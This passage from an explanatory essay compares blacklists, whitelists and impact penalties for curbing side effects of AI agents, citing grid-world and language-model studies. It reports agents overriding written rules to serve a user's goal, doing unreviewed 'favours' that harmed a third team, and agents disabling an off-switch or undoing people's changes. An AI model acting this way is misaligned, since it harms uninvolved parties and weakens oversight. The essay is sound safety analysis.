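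That evidence is limited. Each condition had only 10 or 20 episodes per model, and Opus 5.5 showed signs of suspecting that it was in a test. Kanchi also didn't give either model an unprotected third party to harm.

An agent can know a rule and still not act on its purpose. In Lee and colleagues' sample of violations under pressure, the agents had usually written the rule down, and 83% of the time they gave the user's goal as their reason for overriding it. Violation rates also varied by model. When the rule was in a document and the agent was under pressure to finish, GLM 5.3 broke it in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. A leakage rate measured on one model could therefore be a poor predictor of another's, even with the same rule and files.

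## Do whitelists leak less than blacklists?

A blacklist and a whitelist can have the same effect on everything their writers know about. In the three-archive example, allowing the agent to use only B is the same as forbidding it to use A and C. The two lists differ on anything nobody thought of, which a blacklist allows and a whitelist forbids.

If only B is available, its use rises from 30 to 45 units, while use of A and C falls by 60 in total. The leakage rate is 25%, the same as when only C was left and lower than the 40% when the rule forbids only A. But the agent frees only 45 units of space, half the 90 it frees without the rule. The value of that space minus the agent's effort also halves, from 2,700 to 1,350, whereas the ban on A reduces it only to 2,160.

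Suppose another team sets up a fourth archive, D, after the company has written its rule. Without any rule, the agent would take about 26 units from each of the four. If a blacklist forbids A and C, the agent takes 36 units each from B and D, and the leakage rate is 40%. If a whitelist allows only B, the agent takes 45 units from B and none from D, and the leakage rate is 25%. If D is five times as fragile as the others, total harm is 206 with no rule, 216 with the blacklist and 45 with the whitelist.

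A blacklist can therefore push an agent towards things nobody has assessed. A whitelist pushes it towards things somebody has approved, which helps only if the approval was sound. The table uses the example with three archives again to show what happens if the company approves the wrong one.

| Rule | Units taken from A, B and C | Total harm if all are equally fragile | Total harm if C is five times as fragile | Total harm if B is five times as fragile |
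|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30, 30, 30 | 90 | 210 | 210 |
| A forbidden | 0, 36, 36 | 72 | 216 | 216 |
| Only B allowed | 0, 45, 0 | 45 | 45 | 225 |

A whitelist also limits where the agent can do damage, but not how much it does there. If the agent must have 90 units, it takes all of them from B, and the leakage rate is 100%. The 25% rate also excludes market leakage, such as when the agent gives up and an engineer clears C by hand.

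### Blocking actions and permitting changes

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a learned blacklist. A model trained on human feedback would recognise actions that can lead to unacceptable outcomes, and the system would block them. The paper calls these blocks "side-constraints". They can work better than a penalty because an agent may accept a penalty now to earn a larger reward later. For example, if deleting customer records loses an agent 50 points but lets it finish a task worth 80, it will delete them.

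Blocking an action removes that option but not the agent's reason to look for a substitute. It also requires the people giving feedback to understand which actions are dangerous. Leike and colleagues expected that in some domains these people would need help from other AI systems.

In the same year, the alignment researcher TurnTrout, in *Worrying about the Vase*, proposed the reverse: allow a few kinds of change and penalise all others. The method works as follows:

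1. The agent divides what it sees into objects and estimates what each one is, for example 98% likely to be a vase and 2% likely to be broken glass.
2. Its designers show it examples of acceptable changes, such as videos of other agents at work. These changes form the whitelist.
3. Whenever the agent's actions shift its estimate from one kind of object to another, it pays a penalty proportional to the shift, unless that change is on the whitelist.

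The whitelist specifies the direction of each permitted change, so it could allow an agent to turn broken glass into a vase without allowing the reverse. TurnTrout tested the method in 100 randomly generated grid worlds, where agents earned reward for reaching a goal quickly. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases. With reasonable amounts of sensor noise, the agent with the whitelist finished every level without a side effect.

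According to TurnTrout, an incomplete whitelist means "missed opportunities, but not unsafe behavior". This is true only of changes that the agent's categories can describe, so a whitelist can still leave some harm uncovered. The method would not penalise an agent for passing a powerful magnet over a hard drive, because the drive would still be classified as a hard drive. It would miss the storage agent's deletions for the same reason. An agent could also make a forbidden change so slowly that the method treated it as sensor noise.

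The penalty can also create new harm. It applies to changes people make as well as the agent's own, so the agent has a reason to stop people from changing things. TurnTrout calls this "clinginess" and suggests that an agent might put objects into a protected stasis before starting its task. A critic in the comments on *Worrying about the Vase* considered this the most damning problem, because a safeguard should not make a well-behaved AI behave worse. Such interference would be leakage, since the agent would have no reason to interfere without the rule.

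### Asking before changing something

A strict whitelist stops an agent from using things that are safe but that nobody has approved. Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), reduce this problem by letting the agent ask. Their agent sorts the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it may not, and those it is unsure about. It leaves the uncertain ones unchanged unless a person says it may change them.

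In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The fastest route crosses a clean carpet, which the robot would dirty. Other routes require it to open a door, and some also require it to move one of two boxes that might contain something fragile. The robot doesn't know whether the user would mind any of this.

The robot first plans as if it could change everything and finds the route over the carpet, so the carpet is worth asking about. It then plans again with the carpet locked and finds a route that moves a box and opens the door, so those are worth asking about too. It continues until locking more features reveals nothing new to ask about. It never asks the user about a third box and another door, because no best route would disturb them.

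The robot can ask only once, about a limited number of features, so it chooses the question with the smallest worst-case regret. Suppose the storage agent can ask about one archive, and its current safe plan is worth 10. Permission to use A would raise the value to 50, and permission to use C would raise it to 40. If the agent asks about A but only C is available, its regret is 40 − 10 = 30. If it asks about C but only A is available, its regret is 50 − 10 = 40, so it should ask about A.

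Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 simulated trials in which a robot crossed a six-by-six grid with ten carpets. Their method always found a question with the smallest worst-case regret, and its advantage over simpler methods was largest when many carpets mattered and the robot could ask about only a few.

The method assumes that the robot already has a safe plan to improve on. A 2020 follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, drops this assumption. Its agent tries to find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, using as few questions as possible on average. If none exists, the agent stops. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that this makes the approach unsuitable when some side effect is unavoidable and the agent must still do the job with as little damage as possible.

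Asking makes protection depend partly on what the user knows. If the user wrongly believes that the backups are duplicates and says yes, the harm moves to the backups with the user's permission. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the agent has a complete model of its surroundings. The "unknown" features are ones the agent knows about without knowing whether it may change them. A folder missing from the model would have no protection.

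Software outside the agent can close that gap. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a permission system for agents built on language models. The system intercepts each attempt to use an application or web page and allows it only if the user has granted a matching permission. Each permission combines a resource with an action, such as reading January's calendar entries. An agent asked to find time for a meeting might delete existing events to make room, but it couldn't if the user had allowed it only to read and create events.

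The system can't determine whether a permitted action is the right one, and it can't correct a permission the user granted by mistake. An agent with permission to change anything in October could still cancel the wrong meeting.

### Permitted plants and prohibited plants

Australia switched from a blacklist to a whitelist for imported plants in 1998. Until then, officials checked plants against a list of prohibited species, many of them known weeds in other countries. According to the Australian Department of Agriculture's *Development of the Weed Risk Assessment (WRA) system*, a 1996 review concluded that this list did too little to keep out new weeds. Under the whitelist, the law prohibited every plant species not on a permitted list, and officials had to assess a new species before adding it.

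The assessment consists of 49 questions about a plant's biology, ecology, distribution and undesirable traits. According to the *Agricultural Weed Assessment Calculator*, officials accept plants that score below one and reject those that score above six. Plants that score from one to six need further evaluation.

*Accuracy and implications of implementing the Australian Weed Risk Assessment* (Gordon, 2008) reports average results from tests in several parts of the world. The assessment correctly rejected 90% of major invaders and correctly accepted 70% of harmless plants. A second round of screening reduced the share of undecided cases from 27% to 10%.

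These rates are worse for importers than they sound, because most plants never become weeds. Caley, Lonsdale and Pheloung found that the chance that a high-scoring plant is a weed depends heavily on how common weeds are. Australia has close to 29,000 introduced plant species, according to the department's *Reasons for the Weed Risk Assessment system*. About 3,300 of them (11%) have established themselves in the wild, and state and territory laws class about 500 (2%) as noxious. Applying Gordon's rates to 1,000 new plants gives the following results.

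| Outcome | If 2% would become weeds | If 11% would become weeds |
|---|---|---|
| Weeds rejected | 18 | 99 |
| Weeds accepted or undecided | 2 | 11 |
| Harmless plants accepted | 686 | 623 |
| Harmless plants rejected or undecided | 294 | 267 |

At the lower rate, only about 6% of the plants that importers lose or have to wait for would have been weeds, compared with 27% at the higher rate.

The whitelist can still be worthwhile because a bad weed costs so much. Weeds cost Australian agriculture an estimated A$4 billion or more a year. An economic analysis cited in the *Agricultural Weed Assessment Calculator* found that the system would pay for itself within a decade and save up to A$1.8 billion over 50 years. The University of Notre Dame's *New study demonstrates economic value of invasive species screening programs* reports that Keller, Lodge and Finnoff also found a net economic benefit,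 although critics had worried that such a system would exclude many profitable plants for every invader it caught.

Screening imported animals, including those sold as pets, may also be worth the cost. UC Davis' *Risk assessments to block invasive wildlife pay off, study shows* reports an estimate that a national screening system for reptiles and amphibians entering the United States would bring net benefits of about $54,000 to $141,000 per species, assuming that species which establish themselves do moderate damage. The system is only a proposal, so the estimate can't show how pet buyers would respond to it.

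Australia had a whitelist at its border and blacklists inside the country. According to *Stopping weed invasions*, a fact sheet from the Invasive Species Council, which campaigns for whitelists, people outside Western Australia could sell and move more than 90% of weeds or potential weeds without restriction. Western Australia used a whitelist. The council's *A safe list to stop new weeds* credits that list with keeping out many hundreds of potentially weedy species, although officials cleared most of the new plants they assessed.

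However, none of these figures is a leakage rate. To calculate one, researchers would need to know whether a ban on one garden plant led nurseries to import more of an unlisted relative. The Australian evidence therefore supports whitelists as protection against unforeseen harm, but only indirectly supports the claim that they reduce displacement.

Australia's experience also shows that a whitelist with broad entries can have the same weakness as a blacklist. The original permitted list included 2,913 entries that each covered a whole genus, a group of related species. Importers could bring in any species in those genera, including ones nobody had assessed. In 2006 the government finished replacing these entries with the names of species already present in Australia. The department's *Permitted Seeds List* still allows every species of orchid. A rule that lets an AI agent "delete anything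 in the temporary folder" is similarly broad, because it covers whatever somebody later puts there.

### When another agent has the permission

One agent's whitelist can also fail when a second agent has a different whitelist. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave two agents separate coding tasks in a shared workspace. Each agent could edit only the files it owned and had to ask a reviewer for any other change. After two warm-up tasks, the reviewer was unavailable for the remaining ten.

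In each task, one agent needed a change to a file that the other agent owned. The owner could make the change within its own access limits, but doing so bypassed the review. Nobody told the owner to help, and it gained nothing by helping. In some tasks, the obvious change would break software belonging to a third team that took no part.

Across four models, owners did at least one such favour in 58.8% of runs. In the tasks with a trap, 43.7% of favours harmed the third team, although there was always a safe way to help. The work moved from an agent that lacked permission to one that had it, as in market leakage. But the experiment never let the first agent edit the file itself, so it can't show whether the access limits increased the harm. The models also differed widely. Claude Sonnet 5.5 usually found the safe way to help, and at most 1.4% of its favours in the tasks with a trap did harm.

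The researchers then gave agents running on GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, different instructions.

| Instruction | Tasks with a favour | Harmful share of favours in trap tasks | Tasks where the agent needing help succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 44.7% | 86% |
| Send requests only to the reviewer | 61% | 44.4% | 61% |
| Edit only what your own task requires | 0% | No favours | 0% |

The instruction about requests works like a blacklist with one entry, asking the owner directly. Direct requests stopped, but owners could still see the messages to the reviewer and act on them. Favours that owners volunteered in this way rose from about 52% of tasks to 61%, which replaced about 28% of the favours that the instruction stopped. Each condition had only 20 runs, so chance may explain some of the increase. The volunteered favours are also a loophole rather than leakage, because they harm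 the same third team.

The strict task boundary is a whitelist, and it eliminated both the favours and the harm they caused. However, no agent that needed help finished its task, because the reviewer never came back. Kanchi's safeguards confined agents in a similar way without stopping their work, but those agents had a harmless way to finish. A whitelist blocks less useful work when somebody can quickly approve an exception, as Zhang's user and Australia's plant assessors do.

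Choudhury and colleagues also propose a less strict rule. It lets an agent make a change outside its own task if a safety check certifies that the change will harm nobody except possibly the agent it is meant to help. They prove that this rule prevents harm to third parties if the check never approves a harmful change and the reviewer's approvals and the agents' ordinary edits are also safe. The rule is still a whitelist, because it forbids anything the check can't certify. They didn't build such a check, so the rule is untested.

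A weaker alternative is to tell agents after each task what they have broken. When this was tested on tasks with a trap, harmful favours fell from about 34 per 100 tasks to about 18 if the report identified the edit responsible. The success rate of agents needing help rose from 77.5% to 83.5%. Such feedback lets an agent learn from breaking a program that somebody can repair, but it comes too late to save a deleted backup with no other copy.

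### The case for a firm ban

A short blacklist has practical advantages. Everyone can understand "never delete customer records", a program can enforce it, and people can check the log to see whether the agent obeyed. A whitelist is also easy to check, but whoever writes it has to anticipate everything the job legitimately requires. If the list is too narrow, people may respond by approving one as broad as Australia's list of 2,913 genera.

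A leaky ban can also do a lot of good when the thing it protects matters far more than what gets harmed instead. Suppose each unit lost from archive A does ten times as much harm as a unit lost from B or C.

| Rule | Total harm | Value of the space freed, minus effort |
|---|---|---|
| None | 360 | 2,700 |
| A forbidden | 72 | 2,160 |
| Only B allowed | 45 | 1,350 |

The ban on A pushes 12 units of use onto B and C but prevents 300 units of harm at A, so the leakage rate weighted by harm is only 4%. The ban achieves 91% of the whitelist's reduction in harm, and the agent loses only 40% as much use. Even if the agent must have its 90 units and takes them all from B and C, the leakage rate is 10% and total harm falls from 360 to 90.

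An archive that nobody thought of is less of a threat here too. If the agent could also use D, a ban on A would increase total harm only if D were more than 58 times as fragile as B, or almost six times as fragile as A. A company that knows what its most valuable data is can be fairly confident that it hasn't left anything like that off its list, so it has much less reason to use a whitelist than a company that doesn't know.

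The company can also use both a whitelist and a blacklist. It could let the agent delete files only in the temporary folder and forbid it to delete customer records anywhere. If someone later saved a customer record in that folder, the ban would still protect it.

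## Do penalties on total impact avoid displacement?

A ban on one archive pushes the agent towards the others because it can still use them for free. An impact penalty puts a price on all of them. In the three-archive example, suppose the agent pays a charge of 12 for each unit it takes, whichever archive the unit comes from. It stops when the effort for one more unit plus the charge equals what the unit is worth, so

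$$x + 12 = 60 - \frac{3x}{3}, \quad \text{which gives } x = 24.$$

Under the charge, the agent takes 72 units in total, the same as under the ban on A. But the ban raises the use of B and C from 30 units each to 36, while the charge lowers the use of every archive to 24.

| Rule | Units taken from A, B and C | Total harm if all are equally fragile | Total harm if C is five times as fragile | Total harm if A is five times as fragile | Value of the space freed, minus effort |
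|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30, 30, 30 | 90 | 210 | 210 | 2,700 |
| A forbidden | 0, 36, 36 | 72 | 216 | 72 | 2,160 |
| Charge of 12 on all three | 24, 24, 24 | 72 | 168 | 168 | 2,592 |

The charge reduces the value of the agent's work by 4%, compared with 20% for the ban, because the agent gives up the least worthwhile units from each archive instead of a whole archive. The last column leaves out the charge itself, which only affects how the agent ranks its options. The ban is still much better if A is the fragile archive and the company knows it.

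The charge works only because this agent can accept fewer units. An agent that must have 90 units takes 30 from each archive with or without the charge.

### Three measures of impact

Most of an agent's surroundings don't come in countable units, so designers need a more general measure of change. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at time $t$ as

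$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

where:

- $s_t$ is the state of the world and $a_t$ is the agent's action;
- $r$ is the reward for the task;
- $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline, a state to compare the real one with;
- $d$ is the deviation, a measure of how far the real state is from the baseline;
- $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty relative to the task.

Their measure of deviation, relative reachability, is based on which states the agent could still bring about. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

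$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi} \, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $\pi$ is a plan of action, $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the plan takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes distant states count for less. If $\gamma_r = 1$, reachability is simply the chance of ever getting there. The deviation is the average loss of reachability over the set $S$ of all states:

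$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

For example, suppose a robot in an empty room, four squares by four, has to clear a box from one of the four inner squares. It can push the box but not pull it. If it pushes the box left, the box will be against a wall, and the robot can then only slide it along that wall. If it pushes the box right, the box stays on an inner square, but the robot must first walk two extra steps to reach the other side, and it loses one point for each.

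If we ignore discounting and the robot's own position, the state is only the location of the box. The robot can push the box from an inner square to all 16 squares, but from the wall to only four and from a corner to only one. The deviation is therefore 0 for pushing right, 12/16 (0.75) for pushing left, and 15/16 (0.94) for a corner. With any $\beta$ above about 2.7, the penalty for pushing left exceeds the two points the robot would save, so it takes the longer route. A simpler measure, based only on whether the robot could restore the original state, would give 1 for both the wall and the corner.

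Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals $R_1, \dots, R_n$, which can be random, and the agent pays for any change in how well it could pursue them:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda \, \frac{\sum_{i} \left|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_{i} Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}$$

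$R$ is the reward for the task, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the penalty, like $\beta$ above. $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could expect under goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued only that goal. The denominator keeps the penalty on the same scale whether the goals' rewards are large or small.

Suppose the robot has two auxiliary goals, getting the box to a marked inner square and getting it to a marked square on the left wall. Each goal is worth 1 if it is still possible. Pushing the box left makes the first goal impossible, so the penalty is $\lambda \times 1/2$. If the wall square were the only auxiliary goal, there would be no penalty for pushing the box left.

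The third method gives a reward for keeping options open instead of a penalty for closing them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, argue that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. At time $T$, the agent earns an extra

$$r_{\text{aux}} = \beta \, D(s_T) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s_T, s'_T)$$

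where $F(i)$ is the probability that the next task is task $i$, and $D$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before that, with $\gamma$ the usual discount factor. In a world without chance, $V_i^* = \gamma^{\max(n, n')}$, where $n$ is the number of steps needed to complete task $i$ from the current state and $n'$ the number needed from the baseline state. Because the larger number counts, the agent earns nothing for preserving an option that would have disappeared anyway.

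If the robot's next task is equally likely to be putting the box on any of the 16 squares, the robot earns $\beta$ at the end for having pushed right and $\beta/4$ for having pushed left. The difference is $0.75\beta$, the same as under relative reachability. The paper shows that the two methods give identical incentives in any deterministic environment.

Relative reachability also suits the storage agent in one respect. Without discounting, it gives no penalty for deleting a file that has an exact copy elsewhere, because the agent could restore the file. It does penalize deleting a file with no copy, which can't be undone. However, the penalty grows more slowly than the damage. If each file either exists or doesn't, deleting one irreplaceable file makes half of all possible states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Deleting a second raises the penalty to 0.75, and a third to 0.875. The first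 deletion adds more to the penalty than all the later ones together, so an agent that has already destroyed one file has less reason to spare the next.

### Choosing a baseline

A bad baseline gives an evaluator a wrong number, but it also makes an agent behave badly, because the agent can earn reward by pushing the world towards that baseline. The grid-world researchers compared three baselines.

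**The starting state** is the world as it was when the agent began. A penalty measured from this baseline counts changes the agent didn't cause. An evaluator makes the same mistake by comparing a forest before and after a reserve opens and blaming the reserve for clearing that higher crop prices caused. The penalty gives the agent a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In one of Krakovna's grid worlds, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent takes the sushi off the belt. TurnTrout found the same "clinginess" in a whitelist of permitted changes.

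The **inaction** baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. Conservationists try to estimate the same kind of counterfactual from a distant forest. With this baseline, the agent is no longer penalized for changes that other people make, but it is still penalized for the intended results of its task. In another grid world, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, which researchers call offsetting.

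**Stepwise inaction** compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized only once for each change, so it has no reason to undo its work afterwards. But this is like resetting a reserve's baseline every year to whatever forest remains, so that earlier clearing is no longer counted. For example, an agent on its way to a shop might leave the front door open, letting the wind knock over a vase inside. If the penalty includes predicted later effects, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. Once it is outside with the door open, doing nothing would also lead to the broken vase, so closing the door would not reduce its penalty.

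Krakovna and colleagues used this example in 2020 to argue for returning to the inaction baseline. The agent should close the door but should not put the vase back on the belt, even though both actions reverse an effect of something it did. None of the three baselines encourages closing the door without also encouraging or ignoring putting the vase back.

In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues could compute the baseline exactly because they gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. An agent in an office would have to predict what its coworkers would have done if it had done nothing.

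### Results in grid worlds

These early experiments used simple agents that learned by trial and error in worlds of a few dozen squares. Krakovna's 2018 tests scored behaviour from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (ideal). In a world where the quickest route pushed a box into a corner, agents without a penalty scored 0, while agents with a relative reachability or attainable-utility penalty scored close to 1 with every baseline. In the sushi world, the effect of the penalties depended on the baseline. Agents without a penalty scored 0.8, while agents with either penalty scored 0 when the baseline was the starting state and close to 1 when it was either form of inaction.

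Turner and colleagues tested several designs on five worlds, each with one tempting side effect.

| Design | Box in a corner | Bumping into a person | Disabling the off-switch | Putting the vase back | Blocking a pallet on its way to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Attainable utility, inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
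| Attainable utility, stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Three of the penalties made an agent fail a test it passed without a penalty. The table also shows that a penalty can protect something its designers never mentioned. The auxiliary goals were random, and in the box world five of them were enough to keep the agent from ruining the box's position. Turner and colleagues say this happens because most goals depend on some of the same things, so an action that damages one goal usually damages many others.

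The 2020 tests of the future-task method included a puzzle in which boxes stand between the agent and the coins it collects. Without any extra reward, the agent left every box permanently stuck in both the two-box and three-box versions. A reward for being able to return to the starting state didn't help, because collecting a coin already made that impossible. The future-task agent left no boxes stuck in the two-box version. The three-box version was too large for the exact method, but an agent using a neural network to approximate it left 1.04 boxes stuck on average.

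### A penalty that moved harm

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a larger and less predictable test, built on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies according to how many living neighbours it has. The agent earns points for creating some patterns or removing others. Fragile green patterns get in its way. In some levels, "spawners" also produce yellow cells at random, which form patterns that usually grow back if disturbed.

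Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state, then measured the damage to each colour as a share of the maximum possible. These are the results for removing red cells in levels with spawners:

| Weight of the penalty | Share of the task score earned | Damage to green patterns | Damage to yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
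| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Without a penalty, the agent did almost no harm to the yellow patterns, and its yellow score was close to the roughly 0.1 that chance variation alone produces. With a penalty weight of 0.5, it destroyed nearly all of them, while damage to the green patterns barely fell. The yellow cells had appeared after the start, so each one counted as a change, and the agent could lower its penalty by removing it.

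The penalty applied to cells of every colour, but it protected only their original arrangement, which did not include the continuing growth of the yellow patterns. Losing this growth is a harm that would not have happened without the penalty, so it is leakage in all but the narrowest sense. The two damage scores have different denominators, so they don't give a proper leakage rate. But for the weight of 0.5 to have reduced harm overall, the green patterns as a whole would have to matter about 16 times as much as the yellow ones.

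This did not happen in every task. When agents had to build patterns instead of removing them, a weight of 0.5 lowered damage to green patterns from 0.27 to 0.22 and left the yellow score at 0.09.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife. The paper used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network produced from 100,000 frames of random exploration, and compared the agent with one that had no penalty.

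| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, easy | 28% | Higher |
| Removing patterns, easy | About 75% | About the same |
| Building patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% |

The result with spawners is impressive, because an agent with a penalty for any change from the starting state usually earned nothing in that task. But Turner and colleagues counted only damage to green patterns as a side effect. The same measure would have missed the yellow damage in the earlier experiment, so some harm could have moved to the yellow patterns without showing up in their figures. They also found that agents with four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than agents with one, perhaps because they learned the additional goals badly.

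### Penalties for language-model agents

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted attainable utility preservation to agents built on language models. In place of auxiliary goals, they use scores from several "overseers", which can be smaller models. The penalty for option $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s, a_0(s))\right|$$

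where $q_i$ is the score from overseer $i$, $N$ is the number of overseers and $a_0(s)$ is a cautious default option. The agent chooses the option with the highest $U(s,a) - \lambda_t \Delta(s,a)$, where $U$ is its own estimate of how useful the option is.

The weight $\lambda_t$ changes as the agent works:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the harm on the last step, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the weight rises by 0.09 after a violation and falls by 0.01 after a clean step, so nine clean steps cancel out one violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm cannot stay above $\alpha$ in the long run if the default option is harmless and the overseers' scores distinguish every other option from it.

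The test used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with ethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. Each result is the average of ten runs of 100 steps and counts only violations the player could have avoided.

| Accepted rate | Violations, *Hero of Kendrickstone* | Reward | Violations, *Pendragon Rising* | Reward |
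|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| Always the default option | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |

Violations stayed near or below the accepted rate. Accepting a 15% rate did not lower the reward in the first game, but lowered it by about a fifth in the second. Overman and Bayati also report rates close to target in a software-engineering test where the stronger model sometimes had instructions to misbehave.

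The violation rates in the table add up 13 kinds of wrongdoing, from killing to trespassing. If the player had stopped lying and started stealing, the total could have stayed the same. The feedback gives some protection, because the weight rises whenever violations rise. But if every overseer gives a harmful option the same score as the default, $\Delta$ is zero, and increasing the weight won't deter the agent from choosing that option.

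Another experiment compared the adjustable weight with a fixed one in a grid world with eight species, which were abundant in summer and scarce in winter. Each species had its own auxiliary goal, so the penalty covered all of them. The agent with the adjustable weight earned 70 points and the agent with the fixed weight earned 62, at almost the same violation rate (22.9% and 22.5%).

Overman and Bayati also show one 70-step run for each agent in each season. The adjustable weight reduced harm from 88 to 61 animals in summer but raised it from 19 to 55 in winter. The total for both seasons rose from 107 to 116, which means little because these are single runs. Still, they show how a target rate can move harm from one time to another. When the agent does no harm for a while, the weight falls until harm becomes worthwhile for the agent again. The violation rate records only whether a step harmed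 any animals, not how many or which species, so it could not reveal a shift from a common species to a rare one.

### Three ways an impact penalty can leak

A penalty on total impact can still cause leakage because in practice it covers only the impacts it measures. Suppose the company charges 12 per unit for A, B and C, but the agent can also use a fourth archive, D, which the penalty doesn't measure. The charge reduces the amount the agent takes from each of A, B and C from about 25.7 units to 18.9, but increases the amount it takes from D from about 25.7 to 30.9. The leakage rate is 25%, so the charge increases total harm if D is more than four times as fragile as the others.

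Turner and colleagues' point about overlapping goals is the best reply to this. Even a penalty based on random goals may reflect the loss of D if many of those goals depend on it. The reply is weaker for things that few goals need. A backup, for example, matters only after something else has gone wrong, so an agent could delete it and still pursue almost any ordinary goal just as well. Turner and colleagues also acknowledge in their SafeLife paper that auxiliary goals may not capture effects far from the agent.

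A measure can also count a loss but let a gain offset it. An early proposal penalised any fall in the agent's "empowerment", a measure of its overall control over its surroundings. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent could replace the sushi on the belt with a vase, which then breaks, without changing its empowerment. Relative reachability avoids this because it counts each lost option separately and doesn't subtract new ones.

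A penalty that counts every impact can still shift harm onto fragile things if it gives them too little weight. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an imaginary AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. Suppose the fastest reaction releases ten tonnes of harmless oxygen and a slightly slower one releases two tonnes of poison. The system would choose the fastest reaction if there were no penalty, but the penalty may lead it to choose the poisonous one because that produces less waste.

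Equal charges per unit did not have this effect in the archive example, where the use of every archive fell. Problems start when the more harmful option carries a lower charge. If A and B carry a charge of 12 and C a charge of less than 4.8, the agent takes more from C than it would with no charges. With a charge of 2 on C, it takes 32.3 units from C, the leakage rate is 15%, and total harm rises if C is more than about 6.6 times as fragile as A and B. This could happen if the company charged by the number of files and archive C had a few very large ones.

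Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2018 that designers could give more weight to states people care about, and that an agent might learn these weights from human feedback. Designers can do something similar in attainable utility preservation by choosing the goals. Lindner and colleagues reply that this brings back the original problem, because impact penalties were supposed to save designers from having to specify how much everything matters.

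Other agents are the third source of leakage. Under the charge of 12, our agent frees 18 fewer units than it would with no charge. If an engineer still needs the space and clears 18 units from C by hand, C loses 42 units instead of 30. The 12 units saved at A and B are then offset by 12 more lost at C, a leakage rate of 100%. The SafeLife experiments could not have shown this kind of leakage because only one agent was acting.

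An agent that could predict the engineer's reaction might behave no better. If the engineer would delete the backups anyway, the agent can delete them without a penalty, because the outcome matches the inaction baseline. This is reasonable for one agent. But if two agents each correctly predict that the other will delete the backups, neither is penalized for deleting them, even though the backups would survive if both held back.

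### Objections and replies

Lindner and colleagues object that doing nothing is not always safe. If an AI system driving on a motorway stops acting, the car will probably crash, and a penalty that uses the crash as its baseline protects very little. Krakovna and colleagues had already noticed that an agent driving on a winding road would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because by default the car was about to crash. In their 2020 paper, they reply that the baseline represents what happens by default and need not be safe, since its purpose is to avoid penalising the agent for outcomes it didn't cause. That is a fair answer for an agent added to a world that already runs without it, but not for one that people rely on. If the storage agent is also responsible for making the nightly backups, the default is that no backups are made, so the agent is not penalised for failing to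 make them.

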